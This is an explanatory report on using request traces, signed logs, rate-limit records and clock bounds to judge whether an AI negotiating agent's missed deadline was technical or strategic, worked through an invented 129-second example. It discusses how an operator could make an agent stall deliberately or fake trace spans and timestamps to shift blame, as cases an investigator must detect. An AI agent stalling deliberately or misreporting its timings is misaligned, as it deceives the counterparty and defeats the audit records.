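# Using signed logs and request traces to tell whether an AI agent's delay was technical or chosen

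## Where does the time go between an offer and an AI agent's reply?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and send messages on someone's behalf. Companies now use such agents to negotiate. Walmart, for example, uses agents from the firm Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). In such negotiations, a reply sometimes comes late or not at all, and the counterparty (the party on the other side) usually cannot see why. A server may have failed, the model may have written far more than it normally does, or the operator may have wanted the delay. The operator is the party that runs the agent and sets its model, quotas, timeouts and retry rules.

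Several kinds of records can help establish what caused a delay. A request trace lists the timed operations behind one reply. Services keep data on their queues and on customers who exceed their limits. The parties can sign a record of each message and tool call, and some processors can issue a signed statement of which code is running on them. Even a log with perfect timings, however, may not show whether anyone meant to gain from the delay.

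### Why delay can pay

In the standard economic model of bargaining, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties agree without delay. They take turns making offers, each knows what a deal is worth to the other, and a deal one round later is worth a fraction δ of the same deal now. The first offer gives the responder as much as waiting would, so the responder accepts at once. The proposer gets 1/(1+δ) of the gain and the responder gets δ/(1+δ), or about 53% and 47% when δ is 0.9.

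Delay arises when the parties do not know each other's valuations. Any buyer can claim that the goods are worth little to it, so the seller has no reason to believe the claim. Waiting is more credible because whoever has more to gain from a deal loses more by delaying it. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) builds its model on this difference. Suppose a seller asks 60, and waiting would lower the price to 57 but reduce the gain from any deal by a tenth. A buyer who values the goods at 100 gains 40 by accepting now and 0.9 × 43 = 38.7 by waiting, so it accepts. A buyer who values them at 70 gains 10 now and 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 by waiting, so it waits. A seller who understands this can treat the wait as evidence of a low valuation and settle for less. In Cramton's equilibrium, the buyer either accepts the seller's first offer immediately or delays its counteroffer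 just long enough to be believed. Cramton notes that this is one of a continuum of equilibria, so it describes one way rational parties could behave but does not predict that they will.

Deadlines give a second reason to wait. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed automated agents that each have a firm deadline the other does not know. Making an offer suggests that one's own deadline is near, so in equilibrium both sides wait until the earlier deadline arrives, and the agent that faces it concedes everything. This extreme result comes from a simple model. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, modelled something closer to a software agent's situation, because their players also face a random delay in transmitting offers. The players wait at first, make and reject offers later, and reach any agreement near the deadline,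 which they sometimes miss. A missed deadline in this model therefore results from both a player's choice to leave little time and a slow transmission.

The best field evidence comes from eBay, where an offer stays valid for 48 hours. In *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, Fong and Waisman (2025) used data on millions of negotiations there. To separate the effect of a delay from the circumstances of each deal, they used the same person's behavior in an earlier negotiation over a different item with a different opponent. When a buyer took twice as long, the seller became 5% more likely to accept (1.3 percentage points) and less likely to counter, but when a seller took twice as long, the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%. The pattern fits Cramton's theory, but Fong and Waisman write that they cannot test whether anyone delayed on purpose, even with timestamps on millions of offers and responses.

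An operator can also set an AI agent's patience. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, and in most of them the prompt stated how steeply each side should discount later rounds. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design produced in how the gains were split. When leading models from different companies faced each other, buyers took 80.6% of the gains if the buyer was the patient side and 46.1% if the seller was. Delay in these experiments means extra rounds of offers, not seconds, so a patient agent sends another counteroffer, and no agent was holding back a finished message. A missed deadline doesn't imply patience either. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) raised one model's rate of closed deals from 4% to 32% just by telling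 the agents how much time was left.

### When a slow reply costs the deal

An agent has more reason to reply quickly when several sellers compete for the same buyer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents shop among agents for restaurants and contractors. The customers' agents could wait for several proposals and compare them, but they mostly took the first. First proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model, and third proposals in most cases almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was smaller when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a factor of 4.5. Position in the list of search results made little difference to the stronger models, so the effect came from the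 order in which proposals arrived.

The market was synthetic, the agents could not learn from earlier deals, and the models date from 2025. The experiment also varied who came first and did not let anyone miss a deadline. Still, later work has not dismissed the effect. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's preferences as meaningful only if the model first overcomes the effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong primacy bias (favoring whatever comes first) in AI shoppers, which is not necessarily a preference for quick replies. If real markets work at all like the simulated one, a seller's agent that delays loses business, so its late reply looks more like an accident. A buyer with only one seller does not have the same pressure to reply quickly.

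### One turn, step by step

A turn is everything an agent does between receiving a message and sending its reply. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word the same way and points out that one turn can contain many rounds of model calls and tool calls.

The time between an offer and a reply starts with delivery, when the seller's message travels from the seller's system across the network to the operator's server. The operator has no control over this step until the message arrives, and the two sides' clocks may show different arrival times.

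The agent's software then picks up the message, perhaps after other jobs in its queue, and assembles the prompt from the agent's instructions, the negotiation so far and the new offer. This step, which the operator runs, tends to be short. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), the agent's own software took at most 9% of the total time.

Next the prompt goes to the model provider, the company whose servers run the language model. The servers process the prompt, which accounts for some of the wait before the first token (a word or piece of one) appears, and then generate the answer token by token. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed these two stages separately and found that generation time follows the length of the output. The provider decides how much computing capacity to supply, the operator picks the model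 and can cap the length of its answers, and within that cap the model's own output determines how long generation lasts.

That output may be a request to use a tool, such as a stock lookup. The agent's software passes the request on and waits for a result, and how long that takes depends on whoever runs the tool. If an error comes back instead, the operator's retry rule determines whether and when the software tries again. The service can also impose a wait, for example when a customer exceeds a rate limit (a cap on use in a given period). Once a result arrives, the software adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the counterparty, which the operator's software then sends.

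Measurements disagree about which of these steps usually takes longest. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time. Chang and colleagues instrumented ten applications and found that tools and other software outside the model took more time than the model, or about as much, in five of them, and over 70% of the time in an agent that operates a desktop computer. They explain that such results differ because the same application spends most of its time on the model when the model is slow, and on tools when the tools are slow. There is therefore no general base rate for judging a particular late reply, and it is more useful to compare it with the same agent's ordinary turns.

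Even tool calls and model calls can vary a good deal. On one web-browsing benchmark in *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call took 1.19 seconds and the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Chang and colleagues found that model calls within a single coding job differed by a factor of up to 30.

### A reply nine seconds late

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A seller's offer reaches the buyer's agent at 16:58:00 and expires 120 seconds later, at 17:00:00. The agent usually takes 38 seconds to reply. This time it takes 129, and the reply goes out at 17:00:09.

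| Step | Clock | This turn | Usual turn | Who controls the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 16:58:00–16:58:02 | 2 s | 2 s | Operator |
| First model call | 16:58:02–16:58:20 | 18 s | 18 s | Provider, operator's settings, length of the output |
| Inventory tool | 16:58:20–16:59:00 | 40 s | 4 s | Whoever runs the tool, operator's quota and retry rule |
| Second model call | 16:59:00–17:00:06 | 66 s | 11 s | Provider, operator's settings, length of the output |
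| Sending | 17:00:06–17:00:09 | 3 s | 3 s | Operator, network |
| Total | | 129 s | 38 s | |

The first model call takes 3 seconds to produce its first token and another 15 to write 1,200 tokens. The inventory tool returns a rate-limit error after 6 seconds, and after a 30-second wait, the retry succeeds in 4 seconds. The second model call takes 6 seconds to produce its first token and another 60 to write its answer, because the answer is 4,800 tokens long instead of the usual 400. Both calls run at 80 tokens a second, so the provider's servers did not slow down between them.

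The turn took 91 seconds longer than usual. The inventory tool added 36 seconds and the extra writing added 55. Neither delay alone would have made the reply too late. Without the rate-limit error, the turn would have taken 93 seconds, and with an answer of ordinary length, it would have taken 74. A trace provides this breakdown by recording the turn as timed operations (spans), which show the chain of operations that determined the total time (the critical path).

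The seller sees almost none of this. Suppose the two agents communicate through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the agent on the other end as opaque. The seller gets a description of that agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but not the agent's tools, model or plan. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on such tasks lists "working" as one of the states, meaning the agent is actively processing the task. The seller would see "working" whether the agent was waiting for the inventory tool, the agent was writing the long answer, or somebody was holding back a finished reply.

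### Four kinds of delay

Infrastructure delay comes from networks, queues, rate limits, errors or slow services. Model-caused delay comes from the model's output, such as long text, long reasoning, extra tool calls or a request to wait. Operator-caused delay comes from the operator's settings.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gives an example of an operator setting that affects delay. In simulations of its bargaining game, a stronger model did slightly better as the assistant but took more than 40 seconds to respond, and each turn lasted 60 seconds. The designers chose a model that averaged 10.55 seconds and also limited its output and reasoning. If they had chosen the slower model, the operator would have caused the extra half-minute, even if the provider's servers were working normally.

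Strategic delay is delay meant to gain an advantage, and it can use any of these mechanisms. The buyer in the running case could have had a reason to delay. If the offer lapses while the agent appears to be working, the buyer can see whether the seller returns with a lower price without having refused the first one. An operator who wanted this could choose a small quota so that the rate limit causes the delay, or instruct the model to deliberate at length whenever an offer is about to expire.

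But a model can write a long answer without anyone meaning to gain from the delay. Suppose the seller's offer contained an unusual clause that split the delivery into three parts, each with its own penalty for lateness, and the model worked through all three before replying. It writes 4,800 tokens instead of 400, which takes a minute. That delay is model-caused but not strategic. Chang and colleagues measured a similar gap in a research agent, where the call that writes a section of a report took 6.43 times as long as the call that plans the searches, on the same model, because it had far more to read and write. An instruction to stall could produce the same 4,800 tokens with the same timings, and only the prompt or the text itself might differ.

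In the running case, the 55 extra seconds of writing are model-caused. The 36 seconds at the inventory tool appear to be infrastructure delay, and are also operator-caused if the operator chose a quota too small for the job. These labels don't establish whether the delay was strategic.

### Hashes and signatures

All the timings in the table come from the buyer's side, so the seller has an obvious reason to doubt them. Hashes and digital signatures, two standard cryptographic tools, help address this. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and if the formula is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A digital signature links a record to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to compute a signature from the record's hash and publishes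 a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that record.

If the buyer's operator signs a log entry that records the second answer as 4,800 tokens long, and later shows the seller a version changed to 400, the signature check fails. The operator also cannot plausibly disown the original entry, unless someone stole the key. But the operator can still sign a false entry, such as a 30-second wait that never happened, with any timestamp it likes.

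## How does a trace divide a slow reply into its parts?

The breakdown of the 129 seconds in the running case comes from a trace. Engineers developed tracing because they had much the same problem as the seller. At Google, a single web search could involve thousands of machines and many services. An engineer who saw only the total time could tell that something was slow, but often couldn't guess which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system Google built to find out, and current tracing systems still use its basic design.

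### How the records link up

There are two ways to work out which records belong to the same request. One is to infer it statistically from the messages that pass between machines. This takes a lot of data, so it would be hard for the seller, who sees only a few messages from outside. The other way, which Dapper uses, is to attach the same identifier to every record that a request produces. This works better but requires changes to the software.

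For each span, Dapper records a name, start and end times, an identifier and the identifier of its parent (the span that called it). The top span, called the root, has no parent. All the spans of one request share a trace identifier, so a program can rebuild the tree of calls even when the spans come from different machines.

Software usually passes these identifiers between companies in the Trace Context format, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published as a standard in 2020. When the buyer's agent calls the inventory tool, its software adds a header to the request. The header holds a version number, a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits, a 16-digit identifier for the calling span, and flags, one of which shows whether the caller may be recording the trace. If the tool's server supports tracing, it opens a new span, records the received span identifier as the parent, and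 puts the new span's identifier in the header of any further call. Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes a tool server that passes Trace Context to the services behind it in this way.

The spans form one joined-up trace only if somebody collects them all in one place. The buyer's operator has the spans its own software records. The tool's spans go to whatever system the tool's owner uses, if the owner keeps any.

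### What a trace records about an AI agent

An ordinary web trace of the second model call would show little more than a 66-second request to the provider's address. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording traces and similar data, has conventions for generative AI that name the operations and list the details to record for each. An agent's turn is an `invoke_agent` span, a model call is typically a `chat` span, and a tool call is an `execute_tool` span. Cloudflare's *Tracing* describes an implementation that produces one trace per turn, with model calls, tool runs and approvals nested under the `invoke_agent` span.

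For a slow model call, the most useful fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* are the time to first chunk and the token counts. The time to first chunk is measured from when the agent's software sends the request to when the first piece of the response arrives. For the second model call, these fields would hold the 6 seconds and the 4,800 tokens. Reasoning tokens, which a model writes for itself before its visible answer, have a separate field but are also included in the output count.

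Spans also have a field for errors, but it may not record the rate-limit error in the running case. For model calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an error type, such as a timeout or the provider's error code, only if the operation ended in an error. Under the same rule, a single `execute_tool` span around the whole inventory lookup would show 40 seconds and no error, because the retry succeeded. The rate-limit error and the 30-second wait are visible only if the software also records a span for each attempt.

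A trace may also leave out the text of the conversation. OpenTelemetry makes the prompt, the operator's instructions and the model's answer opt-in fields, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Cloudflare documents one agent framework, Think, that leaves out messages by default and another, Flue, that stores them by default. The operator can change either setting. Without the text, an investigator can't use the trace to rule out an instruction to stall.

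These conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and by 21 August the repository had no official release and still listed their status as "Development". In October, *Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026), part of a Chinese-language series on monitoring AI agents, described them as not yet stable and warned that a dashboard that filters on one field name can silently lose data when a software update renames the field.

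Field names already differ in practice. OpenTelemetry's field for the model provider is `gen_ai.provider.name`, which replaced `gen_ai.system`, while Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry* lists `gen_ai.model.provider` for the company's AI gateway, a service that relays requests to model providers. A search for one of these names would miss spans that use another. Some fields are also recent. Greptime (2026), a database company that tracks the releases, dates the field for reasoning tokens to version 1.41, and OpenTelemetry tells software written for version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one. If a trace has no count of reasoning tokens, the software may be too old to record it.

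### Finding the critical path

In the running case, each step waits for the one before it, so the critical path runs through all of them. Suppose the agent also looked up current prices while it waited for the inventory tool, and this lookup took 20 seconds instead of its usual 3. The steps now add up to 149 seconds, but the turn still took 129.

A program can find the critical path by working backwards:

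1. Start at the end of the root span.
2. Among the root's child spans, take the one that finished last, at or before the current moment. Skip any that were still running then, because they can't have held up what came next. If there is a gap between the end of the chosen child and the current moment, count it as the parent's own time.
3. Go through the chosen child in the same way, then move to the moment it started.
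4. Repeat from step 2 until you reach the start of the root.

| Span | Called by | Start | End | Seconds on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole turn | (root) | 16:58:00 | 17:00:09 | 0 |
| Preparation | Whole turn | 16:58:00 | 16:58:02 | 2 |
| First model call | Whole turn | 16:58:02 | 16:58:20 | 18 |
| Inventory lookup | Whole turn | 16:58:20 | 16:59:00 | 30 (wait between attempts) |
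| First attempt | Inventory lookup | 16:58:20 | 16:58:26 | 6 |
| Retry | Inventory lookup | 16:58:56 | 16:59:00 | 4 |
| Price lookup | Whole turn | 16:58:20 | 16:58:40 | 0 |
| Second model call | Whole turn | 16:59:00 | 17:00:06 | 66 |
| Sending | Whole turn | 17:00:06 | 17:00:09 | 3 |

The program works backward from 17:00:09. It counts the sending step and then the second model call, which takes it back to 16:59:00. Both lookups had finished by then, but the inventory lookup finished later, so the program counts that one and moves back to 16:58:20. The price lookup was only starting at 16:58:20, so the program skips it and counts the first model call and the preparation. The seconds in the last column add up to 129. None of them come from the price lookup, which could have taken another 20 seconds without delaying the reply.

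The price lookup does change how long the turn would have taken without the rate-limit error. The inventory tool would have answered in 4 seconds, but the agent would still have had to wait 20 seconds for the prices, so the turn would have taken 109 seconds instead of the 93 it would take with no price lookup. The inventory tool was 36 seconds slower than usual, yet fixing it would have saved only 20 seconds. The critical path shows where time went in the turn that happened, but working out how much time a fault added requires repeating the calculation without the fault.

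The method also has to assume what each step was waiting for, because a trace usually records which operation called which, but not which results an operation needed before it could start. If the second model call needed only the prices, the agent's software could have started it at 16:58:40. The method assigns the next 20 seconds to the inventory tool, but in that case they would come from how the operator's software schedules its work.

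### Clocks that disagree

Each machine timestamps its spans with its own clock. Suppose the inventory tool's clock is 5 seconds ahead of the agent's. The agent's software sends the retry at 16:58:56 and receives the result at 16:59:00. The request takes half a second to arrive, the tool works for 3 seconds, and the result takes another half-second to return. The tool's record shows the request arriving at 16:59:01.5 and the result leaving at 16:59:04.5. On a combined timeline, the tool appears to send its result 4.5 seconds after the agent received it.

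Dapper's analysis tools limit such errors by using the fact that a message always leaves before it arrives. Had the tool's clock been more than 5.5 seconds ahead, the request would have arrived before the agent sent it. Had it been less than 4.5 seconds ahead, the result would have left the tool after reaching the agent. If θ is the number of seconds by which the tool's clock is ahead, then:

16:59:04.5 − 16:59:00 ≤ θ ≤ 16:59:01.5 − 16:58:56, or 4.5 ≤ θ ≤ 5.5.

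The one-second uncertainty equals the time the two messages spent in transit. The tool's 3 seconds of work are not in doubt, because the start and end times come from the same clock. Durations within one machine are therefore usually better evidence than the order of events on two machines.

Comparing both sides' timestamps can show whether a clock error explains a missed deadline. Suppose the deadline is 17:00:00. The seller's log shows the offer leaving at 16:57:59 and the reply arriving at 17:00:10, while the buyer's trace shows the offer arriving at 16:58:00 and the reply leaving at 17:00:09. The two clocks therefore agree to within a second, so a clock error can't explain why the reply left nine seconds late.

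That conclusion holds only if the operator hasn't falsified the timestamps. If the buyer's operator shifted every timestamp in its trace nine seconds earlier, the offer would seem to arrive at 16:57:51, before the seller sent it, and the seller would notice. But the operator could shorten the second model call in the record and claim that the reply left at 16:59:59. The reply would then seem to have spent 11 seconds on the network, which is slow but possible. The bounds would be wider, but the seller would find no contradiction, and the blame would shift from the agent to the network.

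### Turns and steps that leave no record

Recording every request costs money and can slow a service down, so many companies keep only a fraction of their traces. Sigelman and colleagues found that tracing one request out of thousands gave enough information for many common uses. That works for an engineer looking for a recurring problem, because the problem will eventually appear in the sample. A dispute is about one particular request, and if a company traces one request in a thousand, there is a 99.9% chance that it has no trace of that one. Agents' traces are longer and contain more spans, which makes it more expensive to keep them all. Snowflake, which sells software for monitoring agents, writes that teams often sample or drop data to manage costs.

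If the software decides at the start of a request whether to keep its trace, it can't base that decision on how long the request takes. Under OpenTelemetry, the fields that should be available at that point are the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address and port, which would be the same for a late reply as for a punctual one. Tail sampling instead collects all the spans of a turn before deciding whether to keep them. A rule to keep every turn longer than 60 seconds would have saved the trace in the running case. The operator would also need to keep a random sample of ordinary turns to establish the usual 38 seconds for comparison.

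A missing trace is therefore weak evidence against an operator, though how weak depends on the sampling rate. An operator that keeps one trace in a thousand would almost certainly have lost this one by chance. If it kept 95% of that day's traces, chance is a much less plausible explanation. The trace may also be late. At Google, data usually reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% could take many hours.

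Even a trace that survives can have gaps. Google could trace nearly all its software because its programs shared a few common libraries, but Sigelman and colleagues still found some programs that communicated in other ways and did not support tracing. They could only estimate the coverage, because the tracing system cannot detect a program that produces no trace data. AI agents have no such common base. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that someone has to find suitable places in each agent framework to record spans, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work. Some software also records nothing until someone configures it. Apollo GraphQL's tool server, for instance, does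 not export traces by default.

In the running case, the inventory lookup has a 30-second gap, from 16:58:26 to 16:58:56, with no child span. The program was probably waiting to retry, because an error comes just before the gap and a second attempt just after it. But the trace would look the same if the operator's computer had been overloaded or if someone had paused the program. If the operator's retry settings specify a 30-second wait after a rate-limit error, the gap has an ordinary explanation. A gap between the second model call and the sending step would be harder to explain this way, because by then the reply is complete and only has to be sent.

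### The model call as a single block

The longest span in the running case covers work that happened almost entirely on the provider's servers, so the operator can do little more than divide its 66 seconds into 6 before the first token and 60 of writing. The 6 seconds include the trip across the network, any queue at the provider and the processing of the prompt. If the first token had taken 40 seconds, the trace would show a slow start but not whether the provider was short of capacity or the prompt was unusually long. An ordinary input token count would make the second explanation less likely.

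The division depends on streaming, in which the provider sends the answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If the operator's software requests the whole answer at once, the operator gets only one duration and a token count, and can only estimate the writing time from the model's usual speed.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* include measurements that a provider could make on its own servers, such as the time to first token and the time for each further token. Comparing these with the operator's figures would help separate network delay from delay at the provider. But because metrics summarize many requests, they could show that the provider was slow around 16:59 that day and still not settle what happened to this one call.

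Providers have begun to supply traces as well. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* announced that customers can receive spans for each agent turn, model call and tool use, with durations, token counts and identifiers. This gives the operator a second account of a model call, from a company with no stake in the negotiation. The smallest model-side span covers a whole call, so the operator still can't see how much of that time was spent in a queue inside the provider. The spans also go to a monitoring system that the operator chooses, so the seller would still get them from the operator.

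### Why a matching identifier proves little

If another company runs the inventory tool and its log contains the same trace identifier as the buyer's trace, the match helps both companies find their records of the same call. It doesn't show who wrote either record, because Trace Context includes no signature or secret key and the caller can choose the identifiers. For example, customers of Cloudflare's AI gateway can set both the trace identifier and the parent span's identifier in a request's headers.

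The buyer's operator could therefore create a span with the inventory tool's name, a duration of 40 seconds and the correct identifiers, and add it to its own trace, where it would look just like a real one. A span can also give the wrong origin even when nobody has faked it. OpenTelemetry notes that the provider named in a span may not be the actual provider, since several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to models hosted elsewhere.

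A log entry that the seller gets directly from the tool's owner is better evidence, because the owner is independent. The identifier only makes the entry easier to find. A missing match means little, because Trace Context allows a service at the edge of a company's network to discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace. Google's Dapper mostly linked programs that belonged to one company, so Google had little need to worry about these problems. The parties need signatures to show who wrote a record and that nobody has altered it since.

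### Testing traces with known faults

Researchers can test what a trace reveals by causing a delay on purpose and looking at the result. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for groups of agents. The tool records spans for agents' steps, messages, tool calls and model calls, and can inject faults at the same points. It can delay or drop a message, make a tool time out, or return a false rate-limit error from a model. The affected span stays where it would be in a normal run, with a label that identifies the injected fault.

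They tested the tool on 30 programming tasks, running each task five times without a fault, five times with a one-second delay in the first model call, and five times with a one-second delay in a message between two agents. In a simple system with one agent that plans and one that writes code, the delayed model call added an average of 1.05 seconds to the whole run, and the delayed message added 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, a larger system in which several agents design, write and test software together, the delayed model call added an average of 48.1 seconds, and the delayed message added 59.2 seconds.

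Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small delay cascading through many later exchanges. But the medians were much lower, at 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a minority of very long runs must account for much of the average. The paper notes that the same task can unfold differently each time but doesn't report how much the fault-free runs varied, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation unrelated to the injected second.

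Still, the result is a reason to be careful when subtracting one delay from a total. The estimate that the buyer's agent would have needed 93 seconds without the rate-limit error assumes that the model would have written the same 4,800 tokens anyway. If the agent's software had passed the error message to the model, the model might have written some of those tokens about the error, and the tool's failure would then have caused part of the writing time as well.

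The experiments measured how faults affect running time, but did not test whether someone could find a fault without the label. The tool does not yet compare runs or rank likely causes automatically. An auditor could use the same method for a stricter test of the buyer's system by injecting a 30-second delay at the inventory tool, hiding the label, and checking that the trace shows 30 extra seconds there and nowhere else. If the delay appeared in a gap or under the wrong span, the auditor would have reason to trust the operator's other traces less.

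One fault the tool can introduce is a pause before an agent sends a finished message, which is what a seller would suspect of a buyer that replies late. A single rule in a configuration file creates the pause. The message's span gets longer but stays in its usual place in the trace, so without the label, the span alone would not show whether the operator had ordered the wait or the software had been slow to send.

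## What do rate-limit and queue records show?

In the running case, the trace has a 30-second gap between the inventory tool's rate-limit error and the retry. Records of quotas, errors and server load can show whether the request exceeded the operator's quota or reached an overloaded server. They can also show how much of the wait the tool required and how much the operator's software added.

### The token-bucket rule

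Many services enforce their quotas with a method called a token bucket. The tokens are permits to send requests, called credits here to avoid confusion with tokens of text. Each customer's bucket gains r credits a second, up to a maximum of B. A request uses one credit, and the service rejects any request that arrives when less than one credit is left. If a request is rejected with c credits left, the next one can succeed after (1 − c)/r seconds.

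Suppose the inventory tool gives each customer a bucket of 10 credits and adds one credit every 30 seconds. After a quiet period, the operator's agents can make 10 lookups at once, but then only one every 30 seconds. A lookup that finds the bucket completely empty has to wait the full 30 seconds, as in the running case.

An empty bucket is also evidence of how much the account was used in the preceding minutes. This one refills completely in five minutes, so the operator's account must have made at least ten lookups in the five minutes before the error. An agent that takes 38 seconds per reply and makes one lookup each time could have made at most eight. Other work on the same account must have made the rest, and the operator's records should show what that work was.

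Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes token-bucket limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can cause an error even when the minute's total is within the limit. The limits apply to a whole organization, so one team's bulk job can use up the quota another team's agent needs.

Rate limits are also high compared with what one negotiation uses. The lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 400,000 output tokens a minute, and the buyer's agent wrote 6,000 in its late turn. It would take 67 such turns in one minute to exceed the limit. If an operator blames a model provider's rate limit for a late reply, the likely causes are heavy traffic elsewhere in the organization or a lower limit. New customers may start with lower limits, and a customer can set lower limits for parts of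 its organization.

According to its guide to rate limits, OpenAI counts either the maximum answer length that the customer allows or the tokens it estimates from the length of the request, whichever is larger. An operator that allows very long answers can therefore run out of quota while the model writes short ones. At Anthropic, the maximum answer length does not affect the quota.

### Status codes

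A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code. A code in the 200s means success, one in the 400s usually means a problem with the request or the customer's account, and one in the 500s means a problem at the server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is working on a common way to report quotas. Its current proposal is a draft by Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*. The draft and the two providers all use different codes for an exceeded quota and an overloaded server:

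| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer exceeded its quota | 429 | 429 | 429, `quota-exceeded` |
| Customer's traffic grew too quickly | 429, `ramp_limit_exceeded` | 429, `slow_down` | No separate type |
| Servers overloaded | 529 | 503, `server_is_overloaded` | 503, `temporary-reduced-capacity` |

A log that records only the code 429 doesn't show which limit the customer hit. Anthropic returns 429 for rate limits, but also when a customer has reached its monthly spending cap. In the second case, requests keep failing until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap, so an agent could go silent for weeks. If the customer reaches a lower spending limit that it set itself, the code is usually 400.

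The meaning of an error code can also change. On some endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests), OpenAI used to return 503 with the label `slow_down` both when a customer's traffic grew too quickly and when the model was overloaded. An old log with that entry can't show which happened.

Some failures produce no error code. When a provider streams an answer, it sends the code 200 before the text, so an error can still occur afterwards, as Anthropic's *Claude API errors* warns. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, catalogued failures in gateways that pass requests on to several model providers. The most serious ones returned 200 and passed every standard health check. In one, a gateway lost part of the conversation's history, and in another it corrupted the data for a tool call. An agent might have to repeat work after such a failure, and its log would show extra successful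 calls with no sign of a fault. The catalogue has only five entries, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

### Quota headers and request identifiers

A response also carries headers, short labelled fields that come before its main content. Both providers use them to report how much quota is left and when it will refill. The IETF draft would standardize this in two fields. One gives the policy, such as 100 requests in 60 seconds, and the other gives the remaining quota and how many seconds it has to last. Because the second field gives a duration instead of a clock time, it works even if the two machines' clocks disagree.

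The headers of earlier, successful requests can help check a claim about a quota. If the operator's lookups before 16:58 show 3, 2, 1 and then 0 requests remaining, an error at 16:58:26 is expected. If they show 9 remaining a few seconds earlier, the claimed error needs another explanation. One possibility is a sudden rise in traffic, which can trigger a 429 at either provider while quota is left. Polli and colleagues specify that having quota left does not guarantee that the next request will succeed. A service may also lower the remaining quota when it runs short of capacity.

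Every Anthropic response includes a request identifier, which also appears in the text of error messages. The customer can give it to Anthropic's support staff, who can use it to investigate that request. OpenAI also supplies an identifier, and its `openai-processing-ms` header gives the time OpenAI spent processing the request. Subtracting that from the total time the operator measured gives a rough estimate of the time spent in the network and the operator's own software. The header arrives before a streamed answer is complete, so it can't include all the time the model spends writing.

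### How retries turn a short fault into a long silence

The response to a rejected request often includes a `Retry-After` header, which gives the number of seconds the client should wait. OpenAI recommends treating this as a minimum and adding a small random delay, so that many clients don't all retry at once.

In the running case, this header could show whether the tool or the operator's retry rule caused most of the wait. If its value was 30 seconds, the retry at 16:58:56 came as early as the tool allowed. If it was 5, the retry rule added the other 25 seconds, and without that addition the reply would have gone out at 16:59:44, in time for the deadline.

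When the header is missing, client software usually uses exponential backoff, in which each wait is longer than the last. Suppose the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, and each failed attempt takes almost no time. The software then tries at 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. If the service recovers after 16 seconds, the software doesn't try again until second 31, so a 16-second fault causes a 31-second silence. With waits that double, the silence can be about twice as long as the fault. The operator's retry schedule determines when the silence ends, which may be some time after the service has recovered.

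Several layers of software may retry the same request. Anthropic's client library retries twice by default, so it sends up to three requests. If the operator's own program also makes three attempts, one model call can become nine requests. OpenAI warns against nesting retries this way. Failed requests to its API count toward the per-minute limit, so the extra attempts can prolong the shortage that caused them. In the running case, the rate-limit error took 6 seconds to come back, which is longer than expected because a server can reject a request with very little work. Hidden retries inside a client library are one possible reason for the delay.

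Timeouts add up in the same way because they often apply to each attempt separately. Three attempts of up to 40 seconds each can take two minutes, plus the waits between them. To explain a long silence, the operator would have to show the retry settings of every layer and a log entry for each attempt.

### Slow replies without an error

A request can also be late because it waited behind others. The simplest model of a queue has one server that handles requests in order. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. The server completes an average of μ requests per second when it is busy, and its service times follow an exponential distribution.

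Let W be the average time from a request's arrival to its completion. A new request finds λW others ahead of it on average, including the one in service, and each needs an average of 1/μ seconds. Its own service takes another 1/μ. Therefore W = (λW + 1)/μ, which gives:

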